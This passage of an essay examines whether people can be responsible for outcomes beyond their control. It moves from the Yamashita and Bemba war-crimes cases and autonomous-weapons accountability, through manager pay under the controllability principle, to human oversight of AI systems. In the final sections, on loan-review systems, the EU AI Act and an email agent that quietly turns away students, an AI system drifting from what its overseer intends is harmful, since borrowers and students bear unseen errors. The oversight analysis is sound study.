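Yamashita took command on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American troops landed on the island of Leyte. By early 1945 he was directing the defence of Luzon from the mountains in the north. During those months Japanese forces tortured, raped and murdered large numbers of civilians and prisoners of war. The worst massacres took place in Manila, about 200 kilometres from his headquarters. He had ordered his forces to leave the city, but naval troops who had only recently come under his command stayed and fought.

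The charge was that he had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his troops, and so had permitted their atrocities. It did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. His lawyers said American attacks had cut him off from most of his units. The prosecutors replied that crimes so widespread must have had his permission or his secret orders. Historians still disagree about how much he knew.

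In February 1946, the US Supreme Court voted six to two to uphold the commission's authority to try Yamashita. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that the laws of war could hardly protect civilians and prisoners if the commander of an invading army could neglect to control it with impunity. Commanders therefore had a duty to take the measures within their power and appropriate in the circumstances. This rule already limits a commander's duty to what he can do. But Stone declined to weigh the evidence, so the Court never considered what was still within Yamashita's power.

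Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He argued that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control of his men, had succeeded, and were now condemning him for failing to control them. They were judging him, Murphy wrote, by "the disorganization which we ourselves created in large part". Murphy would have seen the case differently if there had been proof that Yamashita knew of the atrocities or had some direct connection with them. The army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

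The Americans destroyed Yamashita's ability to control his troops, but an earthquake that cut the same telephone lines would have excused him just as well. Still, Murphy's point shows that Yamashita, unlike a drunk driver, had not disabled himself. He had also had little control earlier, because eleven days is not long to train or discipline an army. He could still be blamed for any failure to use the control he had left, for example over units he could reach. The commission's brief findings did not separate those units from the others.

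### From rank to effective control

Later courts asked more carefully what a commander could have done. In 1948 an American tribunal trying senior German officers at Nuremberg held that an officer's place in the chain of command did not make him guilty unless he had personally failed in some way. Fifty years later the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried several men over the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. It defined a superior as someone with the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. On that test it acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area but did not command the camp. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, although there was no record of his formal appointment.

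The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a similar rule. Under Article 28(a), a military commander is criminally responsible for the crimes of troops if four conditions hold:

1. The commander had effective control of the troops.
2. The crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the troops were committing crimes or about to commit them.
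4. The commander did not take every "necessary and reasonable" measure "within his or her power" to stop the crimes, to punish them, or to refer them to the authorities. International Law Reports' *Prosecutor v. Bemba* reproduces the exact wording.

The consistency rule appears here in both the requirement of effective control and the words "within his or her power". The third condition is stricter on commanders, because a general who carelessly failed to find out about the crimes can be guilty of them.

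The word "or" in the fourth condition also means that the article does not require control at the moment of the harm. Once prevention is impossible, it requires something the commander can still do. A general who hears of a massacre a week later, for example, can still arrest the soldiers who did it. Under this article, Yamashita's prosecutors would have had to show which units he could have reached and what he should have done about them.

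### The acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba

In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement called the MLC, sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. Bemba stayed in Congo. His soldiers raped, robbed and killed civilians. De Beer recounts in *All Necessary and Reasonable Measures* that the trial judges unanimously convicted him in March 2016. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. A comment on the website ICC Forum describes the case as the International Criminal Court's first on command responsibility.

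Bemba responded to the reports of crimes. He set up an inquiry in the capital, Bangui, and another commission in the Congolese border town of Zongo. He gave his troops a speech, wrote to a United Nations representative, and later sent a mission to the town of Sibut. But the trial judges found these measures grossly inadequate. Only seven soldiers stood trial, for stealing minor items and small sums of money, and the Bangui inquiry did not pursue reports of rape. The judges said Bemba could also have, for example, supervised the troops properly, dismissed officers who condoned crimes, and kept soldiers away from civilians. They called bringing the troops home a "key measure". He first considered it in November 2002 but did not do it until March 2003.

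In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander's duty extends only to what he is materially able to do, and that nobody can be blamed for failing to do what they had no power to do (ICC, 2018). Article 28 "is not a form of strict liability", they wrote. Commanders need not take every conceivable measure, and may choose the one that least disrupts their operations if they can reasonably expect it to work. The majority also warned against hindsight. A court must identify specific measures that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in the same position, not just set a list of crimes beside a list of things the commander might have done.

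The majority found seven serious errors in the trial judges' reasoning. One was that they had not properly appreciated the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country. According to Bemba's lawyers, his investigators depended on the local authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. Other errors had little to do with distance. The trial judges had held it against Bemba that he wanted to protect his movement's reputation, though a commander with that motive can still investigate crimes properly. They had blamed him for defects in the inquiries without establishing that he knew of them and could have corrected them. They also had not estimated the number of crimes. The appeal judges found that only one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging were both proved and within the charges.

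In their dissenting opinion, Judges Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Piotr Hofmański (2018) agreed that the duty depends on ability but denied that Bemba had lacked it. Two of his investigations had operated inside the Central African Republic, one of them with local members who helped with language and contacts. The majority took the mixed membership as a sign of how limited he was, but the dissenters thought it showed that he could overcome the difficulty. They added that he had not pointed to any investigation that he had tried and found impossible. They also objected that the majority had overturned findings after looking at a small part of the evidence, when the trial judges had heard 77 witnesses.

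All five judges agreed that a commander should not be held responsible for more than he was able to do, but they split three to two on whether this commander had been. The rule does not specify how hard an obstacle must be to overcome before a commander counts as unable to act.

The dissenters have the better argument about distance. Yamashita lost touch with his troops because an enemy cut him off, but Bemba chose to send his across a border. A commander who expects trouble supervising soldiers abroad has more reason to train them beforehand and decide who will investigate them. Distance also did not stop Bemba from ordering his troops home. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that a general distinction based on a commander's location could let remote commanders shirk their duties. One expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts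 on Responsibility Question* thinks the majority set the bar for commanders "quite low". Still, the majority was right to ask for specific measures, because after a crime anyone can think of something a commander might have done.

### A blank check

Bemba could at least court-martial his soldiers. In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined weapons that choose their own goals and can disregard their instructions, but cannot suffer. Suppose such a weapon kills surrendering soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless, and punishing its commander would be unfair, because the commander did not control its decision. Sparrow concluded that nobody should use such weapons.

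Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that he overlooked the possibility of a president or general agreeing beforehand to accept the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person agrees before knowing how much blame there will be. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' actions as part of the job. In exchange, the person gets the prestige of high office, and perhaps the praise if the weapons behave well.

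Champagne and Tonkens do not recommend such weapons. They expect that a leader who would personally face punishment would insist on evidence that the weapons obey the laws of war. In their view, an army should not deploy the weapons unless someone signs to accept responsibility for them. Picking a culprit afterwards would be scapegoating, but they think willing acceptance beforehand removes the unfairness.

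### Free, informed and paid for

Whether signing makes an officer responsible depends partly on how freely she signed. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a forced signature does not count, and that responsibility then passes to whoever forced it. Career pressure is harder to judge, for example if an army promotes only officers who sign. That policy seems acceptable where officers are volunteers, since nobody has a right to be a general, but less so if a serving officer would lose her livelihood by refusing.

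Maximilian Kiener, whose account of strict answerability applied to the lorry driver, objected to the proposal in 2022, among other things because the commander chooses only once, when she takes the post, and cannot then foresee what she will have to answer for. Letting her refuse later would give her more control, but if she did refuse, there might again be nobody responsible for what the weapons did. A good reply for Champagne and Tonkens is that the army could ask for a new signature before each deployment and keep the weapons in storage if she refuses.

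Making the consent informed is harder. People can knowingly accept an unknown burden, as a father does when he guarantees his daughter's business debts. But he knows that he may lose money, and roughly how. A commander signing for an unpredictable weapon may not know whether she is accepting responsibility for one broken window or for a massacre. If the engineers tell her that a massacre is a serious possibility, her consent is better informed, but deploying the weapon is then reckless. She would deserve blame for deploying it whether or not she had signed.

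Kiener doubts that prestige is enough to compensate the commander. The law usually places the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. Here, the country and the soldiers whom the weapons keep out of danger gain most, but the commander might go to prison. Paying her more would make it fair for her to bear a loss, but it would not make her guilty, just as an insurer paid to cover fire damage is not to blame for the fire.

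### Can anyone agree to deserve blame?

Suppose a commander freely signs the agreement, with good information and for generous pay. She tests the weapon thoroughly and has excellent reasons to think it safe, but it kills prisoners anyway. Kiener argues that her signature cannot make her blameworthy. Blaming people means responding to a fault in them, and she has none. If she were at fault, for example because she had skipped the tests, she would be blameworthy even without signing, so the agreement makes no difference in either case.

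Punishment raises the same problem, because a criminal sentence also expresses blame. A mother might freely and knowingly offer to serve her son's prison sentence, but no court would accept, because she did not commit the crime. In Kiener's view, strict criminal liability does not solve the problem either. It is easiest to defend for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas killing prisoners is a war crime.

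Champagne and Tonkens could say that the commander broke a guarantee. People can guarantee results they don't fully control, and can owe compensation when those results don't come about. But if she deserves blame for breaking the guarantee, it is presumably for signing a promise she couldn't be sure of keeping, which is a much smaller fault than killing prisoners.

Consent can still make it fair for a commander to lose her post after a disaster, or to pay part of her salary into a fund for victims, if she agreed to those terms. It can also give her specific duties, such as testing each weapon herself, so that neglecting them is a real fault. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by the American defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that any accountability gap in AI warfare results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. If that is right, somebody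 will often deserve blame for an earlier decision, and there will be no need for a volunteer.

In practice, armies might also not hold anyone to the agreement. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a similar scheme, limited to non-lethal weapons, in which people who design or use a weapon take a "moral gambit" on its unpredictable behaviour. In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Chomanski replies that armies have little incentive to enforce such a scheme. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law and it punished nobody.

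### Taking responsibility afterwards

Blame may be the wrong thing to try to create by agreement. David Enoch thinks the lorry driver ought to make himself responsible for the child's death. In a 2012 essay, he wrote that people can take responsibility in this way only for things within their agency or at its edge, which he called its "penumbra". The child's death is in the driver's penumbra, and what a small son does may be in his father's. A driver who shrugs off the death is refusing a responsibility he ought to accept, rather than denying one he already has.

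The penumbra has limits, since nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets. Its boundary is vague, but a general's penumbra surely includes the crimes of the army he commands, even if he could not reach the soldiers.

Kiener defends a more precise version of this idea. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm by declaring that they are, much as they can create an obligation by promising. They can do this before or after the harm occurs. Someone who does so owes the victims an explanation, and may also owe them an apology and steps to prevent it from happening again.

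Kiener's argument borrows from David Owens's theory that promises bind us because people have an interest in having authority over what others must do. If you promise to help me move house, I can insist on it or let you off. Kiener thinks that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer by somebody and in deciding whether to demand it. Otherwise, others treat what happened to them like storm damage, as a matter for insurance.

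Not everyone can satisfy this interest. If a passer-by in Oslo declared herself answerable for the Kabul strike, Ahmadi's family would learn nothing and might feel insulted. Kiener therefore restricts the power, in the case of AI, to people involved in developing or using the system. The power is most valuable when held by those whose part was close to the harm or important to it.

The declaration may seem unnecessary, because anyone who can easily give bereaved people an explanation they badly need perhaps already has a duty to do so. Kiener replies that need alone does not give the family a claim on any particular person, and that a real apology requires the speaker to be responsible. His reply is more convincing when dozens of people played small parts and each can point to the others than it is for the commander who ordered the deployment. She contributed to the harm and had a duty to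 guard against it, so under the condition for strict answerability that Kiener proposed two years later, she must answer for it whether or not she makes the declaration.

Kiener thinks that armies may fairly make answering a condition of a commander's post, because it is a lighter burden than punishment. The commander's consent then has much less to justify. An officer who had accepted this condition before the Kabul strike would owe Ahmadi's family an explanation of why the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The family could ask what the operators had seen, who had checked it, and why the Pentagon at first called the strike necessary.

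## A manager judged on results outside the manager's control

A military officer can fairly agree to give up part of her salary after a disaster she could not have prevented. Many company managers accept milder terms of this kind. For example, the manager of a seaside hotel may lose most of her annual bonus because a wet summer reduced the hotel's profit.

Under the controllability principle in accounting, a company should judge managers only by results they can control. This is the consistency rule applied to performance reviews. The hotel's owners could follow it by judging the manager on the wage bill and the state of the rooms, and ignoring the weather's effect on profits. Companies often break the principle, sometimes on purpose, and economists have worked out when they are right to do so.

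### What a result reveals

Bengt Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked what an employer should base pay on when it cannot see how hard someone works. It sees only results, which depend on both work and luck. The employee loses nothing by slacking if the salary is fixed, but if the employer pays for results, the employee's pay depends partly on luck. Holmström called this "excess responsibility" and treated it as a drawback that arises only because the employer cannot observe the work and pay for that instead.

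His main result, which Shavell reached independently, is known as the informativeness principle. A measure is worth adding to a contract if and only if it provides information about what the employee did that the other measures don't. The employee need not control the measure.

One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose work affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine also has a component he doesn't control. If that component fails, he should be paid more than if one of his own parts had failed after the same time. But his pay should still be higher the longer the machine ran, because a long run is evidence that he looked after his own parts well. By contrast, if a natural disaster destroys a crop, the size of the harvest is no evidence of how hard the farm workers worked. Holmström concluded that they should not be held responsible for the loss, except for any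 share of the risk that they would sensibly carry anyway.

### How large a stake?

The principle determines which measures belong in a contract but not how much should depend on them. A simple model gives an answer. Suppose a manager's result is

x = ke + ε

where e is the manager's effort, k is how strongly effort affects the result, and ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance s. Effort costs the manager ce²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a share α of the result. The manager dislikes risk, and under standard assumptions bearing this much of it is as bad as losing rα²s/2 in salary, where r measures the dislike.

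Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, solves the case where k is 1. The general case takes three steps.

1. An extra unit of effort earns the manager αk and costs ce, so the manager works until these are equal, at e = αk/c.
2. The joint gain to manager and employer is the expected result minus the costs of effort and risk, or ke − ce²/2 − rα²s/2. The salary drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. Substituting the manager's effort gives αk²/c − α²k²/(2c) − rα²s/2.
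3. The joint gain is largest when a slightly bigger share would no longer increase it, which means that k²/c − αk²/c − rαs = 0.

Solving for α gives the best share:

α = k²/(k² + rcs)

With r = c = 1 and s = 4, the results are as follows.

| Effect of effort (k) | Best share (α) | Joint gain at the best share | Joint gain if the manager bears the whole result (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
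| 0.5 | about 0.06 | about 0.01 | about −1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The less a manager's effort affects results, the smaller the manager's best share of them. Halving the effect of effort cuts that share by about 70%. The formula supports the controllability principle when a manager has no influence at all, because the best share is then zero, but it justifies a stake in results that are mostly luck as long as effort makes some difference.

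It also shows why employers should be careful with such stakes. They have to offer a salary high enough for the manager to accept the job, so they pay for the risk they impose. Raising the share from 0.20 to 1 multiplies that cost by 25.

A fixed share of the result is only one possible kind of contract, but it has the practical advantage of not rewarding people for delaying sales. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far from the target near the end of the month, she may delay sales until the next month to get a head start. With a fixed share, every sale is worth the same to her whenever she makes it.

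### The hotel next door

The hotel manager has no control over the profits of the rival hotel next door. Those profits would be irrelevant to her evaluation on their own, but they help the owners interpret her results because both hotels had the same weather. If both did badly, the rain is probably to blame, and if only hers did, the owners have reason to look for another cause. *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (Antle and Demski, 1988) brought this kind of reasoning into accounting. Holmström concludes in his lecture that the controllability principle, properly understood, requires companies to base managers' pay on the most informative measure available.

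Suppose the variance in her result is 4, of which 3 comes from the weather and 1 from luck specific to her hotel. Suppose the same is true of the rival hotel next door, and that its manager's effort is predictable. The owners should subtract three-quarters of the rival's unexpected profit or loss from her result. This cuts the variance from 4 to 1.75 and, if k is 1, raises the best share from 0.20 to 0.36. The change gives her a larger stake in how well she runs the hotel and a smaller one in the weather.

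The manager might still complain that if a film star praises the hotel next door, its profits rise and her bonus falls, though she did nothing to deserve that. But she is better off accepting this occasional bad luck than bearing the full effect of every wet summer.

Comparing managers with others can do harm, though. Holmström warns that colleagues who are compared with each other may stop cooperating, or may agree to work less hard. Removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay could also distort their investment decisions, which ought to take oil prices into account. Filtering out luck may also not be worth the trouble. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that the gain from more precise measures shrinks towards zero as the problem of motivating the manager becomes less serious.

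Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan (2007) show in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting: Another Look* that the informativeness principle also has exceptions when several problems of motivation interact. In one of their cases, two people develop ideas together and then carry them out separately. Strong incentives for the separate work can also motivate the joint work, so the employer need not reward the team's result even though both people influence it. In another case, the employer needs motivating too. Tying an employee's pay to something only the employer controls can then make sense, because it gives the employer a reason to do its part.

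### Making managers look for help

In Holmström's theory, managers bear the effects of luck because employers can't measure effort well. Robert Simons, an accounting professor at Harvard Business School, thinks many companies deliberately judge managers on more than they control. He calls all the resources a manager commands the "span of control", and the range of results the company judges the manager by the "span of accountability". When the span of accountability is wider, he calls the difference an "entrepreneurial gap". Managers who cannot reach their targets with their own staff and budget have to persuade other departments to help or find a new way of working.

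*Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) brought together 102 field studies of organisations. Accountability and control matched closely in only a small number of tasks and functions, where the aim was to exploit what the organisation already did well. In most cases accountability was wider than control. strategy+business' *Broader Reach, More Innovation* puts the proportion at 70% and describes an investment bank that wanted more innovation. Its leaders had judged group heads on narrow measures related to transaction volume, but began holding them accountable for winning business and for profitability. By contrast, a technology start-up that had let all its staff pursue company-wide goals such as market share gave them narrow roles when it needed to cut costs.

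These studies are good evidence that mismatches are common but weaker evidence that they work. Simons hypothesizes that companies create mismatches because they want innovation.

A later study, Simons and Dávila's *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (2020), examines Henkel, a German multinational, from 2008 to 2013, drawing on observed meetings and interviews with managers. Henkel's leaders held managers accountable for more than they controlled, to encourage initiative. The share price rose from between €25 and €29 in April 2008 to €73 five years later. But Henkel also reorganised, tried to change its culture, and demoted managers who performed badly, so nobody can tell how much the wider accountability contributed. The shares reached €125 in 2017 but had fallen to about €90 by May 2019, and Simons and Dávila leave open whether the improvement would last.

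The gap is easier to defend because these managers, though they have too little authority and too few resources of their own, can often get help from people they do not command. In the formula, they can increase k. Under the engineers' wide definition of ability, which includes resources at a person's disposal, such a manager may be able to reach a target that her formal authority doesn't cover. The gap then breaks the rule that responsibility should stay within authority, but not necessarily the rule that it should stay within ability. This also suggests that the technique will fail when results depend on something the manager can't influence. A hotel manager can persuade the company's central booking office to answer the telephone faster, but she can't change the weather.

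### When the gap is too wide

Managers tend to perform worse under these arrangements. Fischer, Burkert and Schäffer (2011), in *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance*, surveyed 440 managers and found that judging managers only on what they can control was linked to better performance. The link was explained entirely by how clearly managers understood what the company expected of them and whether they saw its demands as conflicting. The effect was not statistically significant for top managers, and the researchers suggest that top managers cope better with what they can't control.

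Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* analyzed 432 managers from the same survey and also found a benefit. Less controllable measures created stress, but managers responded by interpreting their jobs more flexibly and working with colleagues on problems that none of them could solve alone. The stress may be part of what prompts this initiative, which would make it hard to remove the stress and keep the initiative.

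Trust in superiors may help managers who are judged on results they don't control. Machida and Oshika (2021), in *Perception of the Controllability Principle and its Consequences for Budgetary Control*, surveyed 1,000 Japanese managers. Those who felt less in control of their results used budgets more, and this was associated with more trust in their superiors, more help for colleagues and better performance. But the managers rated their own performance and answered all the questions at once, so the survey cannot establish what caused what.

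Machida and Oshika describe research by Giraud and colleagues (2008), who found that managers were fairly willing to bear the effects of outside events, such as a change in the market. They were more likely to want the company to adjust for events inside it, such as superiors' decisions or failures in other departments. This seems reasonable, because nobody in the company chose the weather, whereas a superior who cuts the hotel's advertising budget and then complains about empty rooms is judging the manager for the superior's own decision. Commander Benson could have made a similar complaint about the Navy's headquarters.

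Even in a company that wants to follow the principle, people may disagree about what a manager controlled. In four experiments, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates can judge the degree of control differently even when it is actually the same (*Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, 2024).

Langevin and Mendoza, in *How can management control system fairness reduce managers' unethical behaviours?*, point out that pressure to meet targets can also lead managers to pad their budgets or manipulate data. Giving managers more control does not reliably prevent such gaming. Cohen, Fehrenbacher and colleagues, in *The Influence of Controllability and Outcome Valence on Cost-Shifting*, ran an experiment on managers who could misreport their costs. When the outcome was bad for the managers, they shifted costs about equally whether or not they controlled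 the project's results.

Sometimes managers can game a measure because they control it. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branches for selling extra products to customers and kept raising the targets. Some managers opened accounts without telling the customers. According to Holmström, the false accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Staff had nearly complete control over how many accounts they opened, but not over how many their customers wanted. A bank that strictly followed the controllability principle might have chosen the same measure. Holmström often advises weakening the reward for what is easy to measure, so that people don't neglect or damage what is hard to measure, such as a bank's reputation.

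### Losing a bonus without being at fault

For pay, the consistency rule is a useful default with justified exceptions. A company may hold a manager to a result beyond her control because the result gives information about her work, because it filters out luck, or because she can find ways to influence it. The engineers' practical objection was that mismatches lead to bad results, but the evidence suggests that only some do.

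The argument depends on the manager being paid to bear the risk. In Holmström's model, the manager knows the risks before accepting the job, can refuse it, and receives enough salary to make it worthwhile. If the hotel's owners announce in August that her salary will now depend on the summer's profits, they have imposed a risk without paying her for it. The same is true if they don't pay her for the risk because they know she has no other way to earn a living.

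The model gives no grounds for blaming the manager. The employer can work out how hard she will work under the contract, so when a bad result comes in, the employer already knows that she worked as agreed. Holmström remarks that there is nothing left to infer. Everyone can know that she is not at fault, but she still loses money, because without a credible prospect of that loss she would have had no reason to work so hard.

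A result by the economist James Mirrlees shows that using such reasoning to justify punishment could produce an efficient system that punishes only the innocent. He studied a model in which luck follows a bell curve, so that extremely bad results are very strong evidence of slacking. The employer can then do best by paying a nearly constant salary and threatening a terrible penalty for results so bad that they hardly ever occur. All the managers work hard to avoid the penalty, so anyone who suffers it is merely very unlucky. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic as a description of pay.

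The hotel's owners can avoid that mistake by keeping the bonus separate from their opinion of the manager. After a wet summer, they can truthfully tell her that she ran the hotel well and that she will get no bonus.

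## People who oversee AI systems

The hotel manager is paid to bear the risk of a wet summer. Organisations also appoint people to supervise AI systems and step in when the systems go wrong. These overseers bear a risk too, because when a system makes a serious mistake, its overseer may be the only person named in the records.

How much an overseer controls depends on the job. Some overseers approve everything a system proposes but have very little time for each proposal. Others let the system act without asking, and control it mainly through rules they gave it beforehand.

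### Three hundred proposals a day

Suppose a company that manages loans for banks uses an AI system to deal with borrowers' requests. The system reads each file and proposes what to do, such as postponing a payment or refusing a request for lower instalments. A human reviewer must approve each proposal before it takes effect. She receives 300 a day, which gives her 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

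That is enough time for many files, such as a request to move a payment from Monday to Friday. But the system may have proposed a refusal because it misread a payslip. To find out, the reviewer would have to open the payslip, compare it with the bank statements and redo the calculation. If that takes ten minutes, she can do it for 48 files a day.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a recommendation from a decision, and a decision from its execution. Formally, the system recommends and the reviewer decides. But if the reviewer has time to read only the system's own summary of a file, her decision adds little to the recommendation.

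She has authority over every proposal and could check any one of them properly, but she cannot check them all, much as the lifeguard could reach either swimmer but not both.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A system that only moves payment dates may not count as high-risk, but one that judges whether a borrower can afford the instalments is much more likely to.

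Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. How much the provider must do depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

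Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here, the loan company), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a division of work in which the provider makes effective oversight possible by design and the deployer organises it.

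Competence and training are parts of ability, so Article 26(2) comes close to the consistency rule. Neither article puts a duty on the reviewer herself or limits how many decisions one person may review in a day. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time and that nobody can oversee a loan system effectively at 96 seconds a file, but a court would have to decide.

No court will do so soon, because in 2026 the EU postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products such as machinery and medical devices.

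### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Training alone does not make people reliable reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received sound recommendations, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. So the doctors resisted many of the bad recommendations, but not all of them.

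Bias in an AI's recommendations may be harder to resist than a wrong diagnosis, because no single choice looks like a mistake. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who worked without AI, or with AI that favoured no race, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people also favoured candidates of that race, up to 90% of the time.

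Neither experiment closely resembles the loan reviewer's day. The doctors had more than twelve minutes for each case, about eight times as long as she has, and half of the recommendations in the altered set were wrong. The errors she has to catch are probably rare and scattered through hours of sound proposals, and she will find it as hard to stay attentive as pilots do with an autopilot. She may well catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did, but the company would have to measure her share to know.

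Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied signal detection theory to the oversight of AI in 2025. The theory helps to show what the company should measure, because it treats separately how well a reviewer can tell bad proposals from good ones and how readily she stops a proposal when in doubt. Suppose 6 of the 300 proposals are wrong, and she stops half of those along with 5% of the sound ones. She then stops about 18 proposals, only 3 of them wrong, so about 15 borrowers wait unnecessarily. She also approves three wrong proposals a day, or about 660 in a working year of 220 days.

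She could catch more errors by stopping more proposals, but more borrowers would wait needlessly. If her manager complains about delays, she will learn to stop fewer. To catch more errors without causing more delays, she needs more time, better information or fewer files, and the company controls all three.

### What the reviewer can fairly carry

The company might tell the reviewer that she is responsible for making sure no wrong decision reaches a borrower. She can't guarantee that. If "ought" implies "can", she has no such duty, even if her job description says she does.

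A person who checks an AI system's decisions can have a duty to make an effort. She can spend her time where a mistake would hurt most, by passing quickly over changed payment dates and reading refusals more slowly. She can tell her manager when the same kind of error keeps appearing, or when the workload makes a proper check impossible. She is to blame for errors she might have caught if she approves 300 files in the first hour without opening them and then goes home, but not for missing a misread figure on the ninth page of a file when she has worked steadily.

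The case is harder when a reviewer has known for months that the checks are worthless and has kept quiet. She is partly to blame, because she let borrowers believe that a person had considered their requests. How much she is to blame depends on what she would have risked by speaking up. A contractor whom the company can dismiss at short notice has a better excuse than a senior employee with a secure job.

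A person can owe an answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose a borrower loses his car because of a wrongful refusal. The reviewer contributed to the loss by approving the proposed refusal, and her role included guarding against such mistakes, so on Kiener's account she owes him an answer even if she did her best. An honest answer might be that she had 96 seconds and read the summary. The borrower should then question whoever decided that 96 seconds was enough.

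It would be reasonable for the company to answer the borrower, and for the reviewer to answer to the company. She reviews 300 files a day, so she is unlikely to remember his, and she can't explain how the system works or why the company bought it. If the company instead presents her as the person who made the decision, she becomes a moral crumple zone, like the driver of the partly automated car.

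The company should also pay any compensation. It chose the workload, it keeps the savings, and it can insure.

### An agent that answers the mail

Baum and colleagues, including the Kiener who wrote about the lorry driver, discuss AI agents, which pursue goals by taking many actions on their own. They imagine the head of a research group who puts an agent in charge of her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, as the loan reviewer does, she would lose most of the time the agent saves her.

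Even approving each decision might not work. The agent turns down a meeting with one student because the slot is taken, and with another because a journalist asked first. Both refusals are sensible. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the refusals have fallen on students, whom she has a duty to supervise. She could not see that harm by checking the refusals one at a time.

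Philosophers who work on meaningful human control distinguish "proximal" reasons, which are close to an action, from "distal" ones, which are broader and more remote. The slot being taken is a proximal reason to refuse. The owner's commitment to her students is a distal reason that ought to shape the whole week. They say a system "tracks" a reason if its behaviour would change if the reason changed. An agent can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones.

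The proposed solution is to do most of the overseeing before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the owner writes down what the paper calls a "normative agenda", which normally contains four kinds of instruction:

- purposes, such as keeping her diary workable and her correspondents informed;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on sending certain files;
- considerations to weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her duty to students;
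- conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, for example when it is unsure or a message is unlike any it has seen.

Afterwards, she reads the records of what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. If she finds that the agent has been turning students away, she may realise that she had a rule about students that she never wrote down. She then adds the rule and checks the following week's records. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral because each round should make the agenda more precise, though they don't expect it ever to be complete.

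A manager with a human secretary does something similar but can leave much more unsaid. The secretary learns what matters from colleagues and years of office life, and the manager can ask whether he understands why a request matters. An AI agent lacks this background, and a conversation may not reliably change how it behaves later. The owner therefore has to spell out more, and the system must accept her reasons and their exceptions, keep records she can realistically read, and apply her revisions quickly and reliably. An accurate log with a million entries would not meet the second requirement.

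### Overseeing as a duty

People who design oversight usually settle the procedure before they ask who is responsible when it fails, and sometimes they find that nobody is. Baum and colleagues try to avoid this problem by arguing, from three premises, that this kind of oversight already fulfils a responsibility.

1. People have duties, because of their roles, to guard against the harms their activities may cause.
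2. The agenda sets out what the owner's role requires of her, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.
3. When the activity is running an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in writing the agenda, inspecting the results and revising it.

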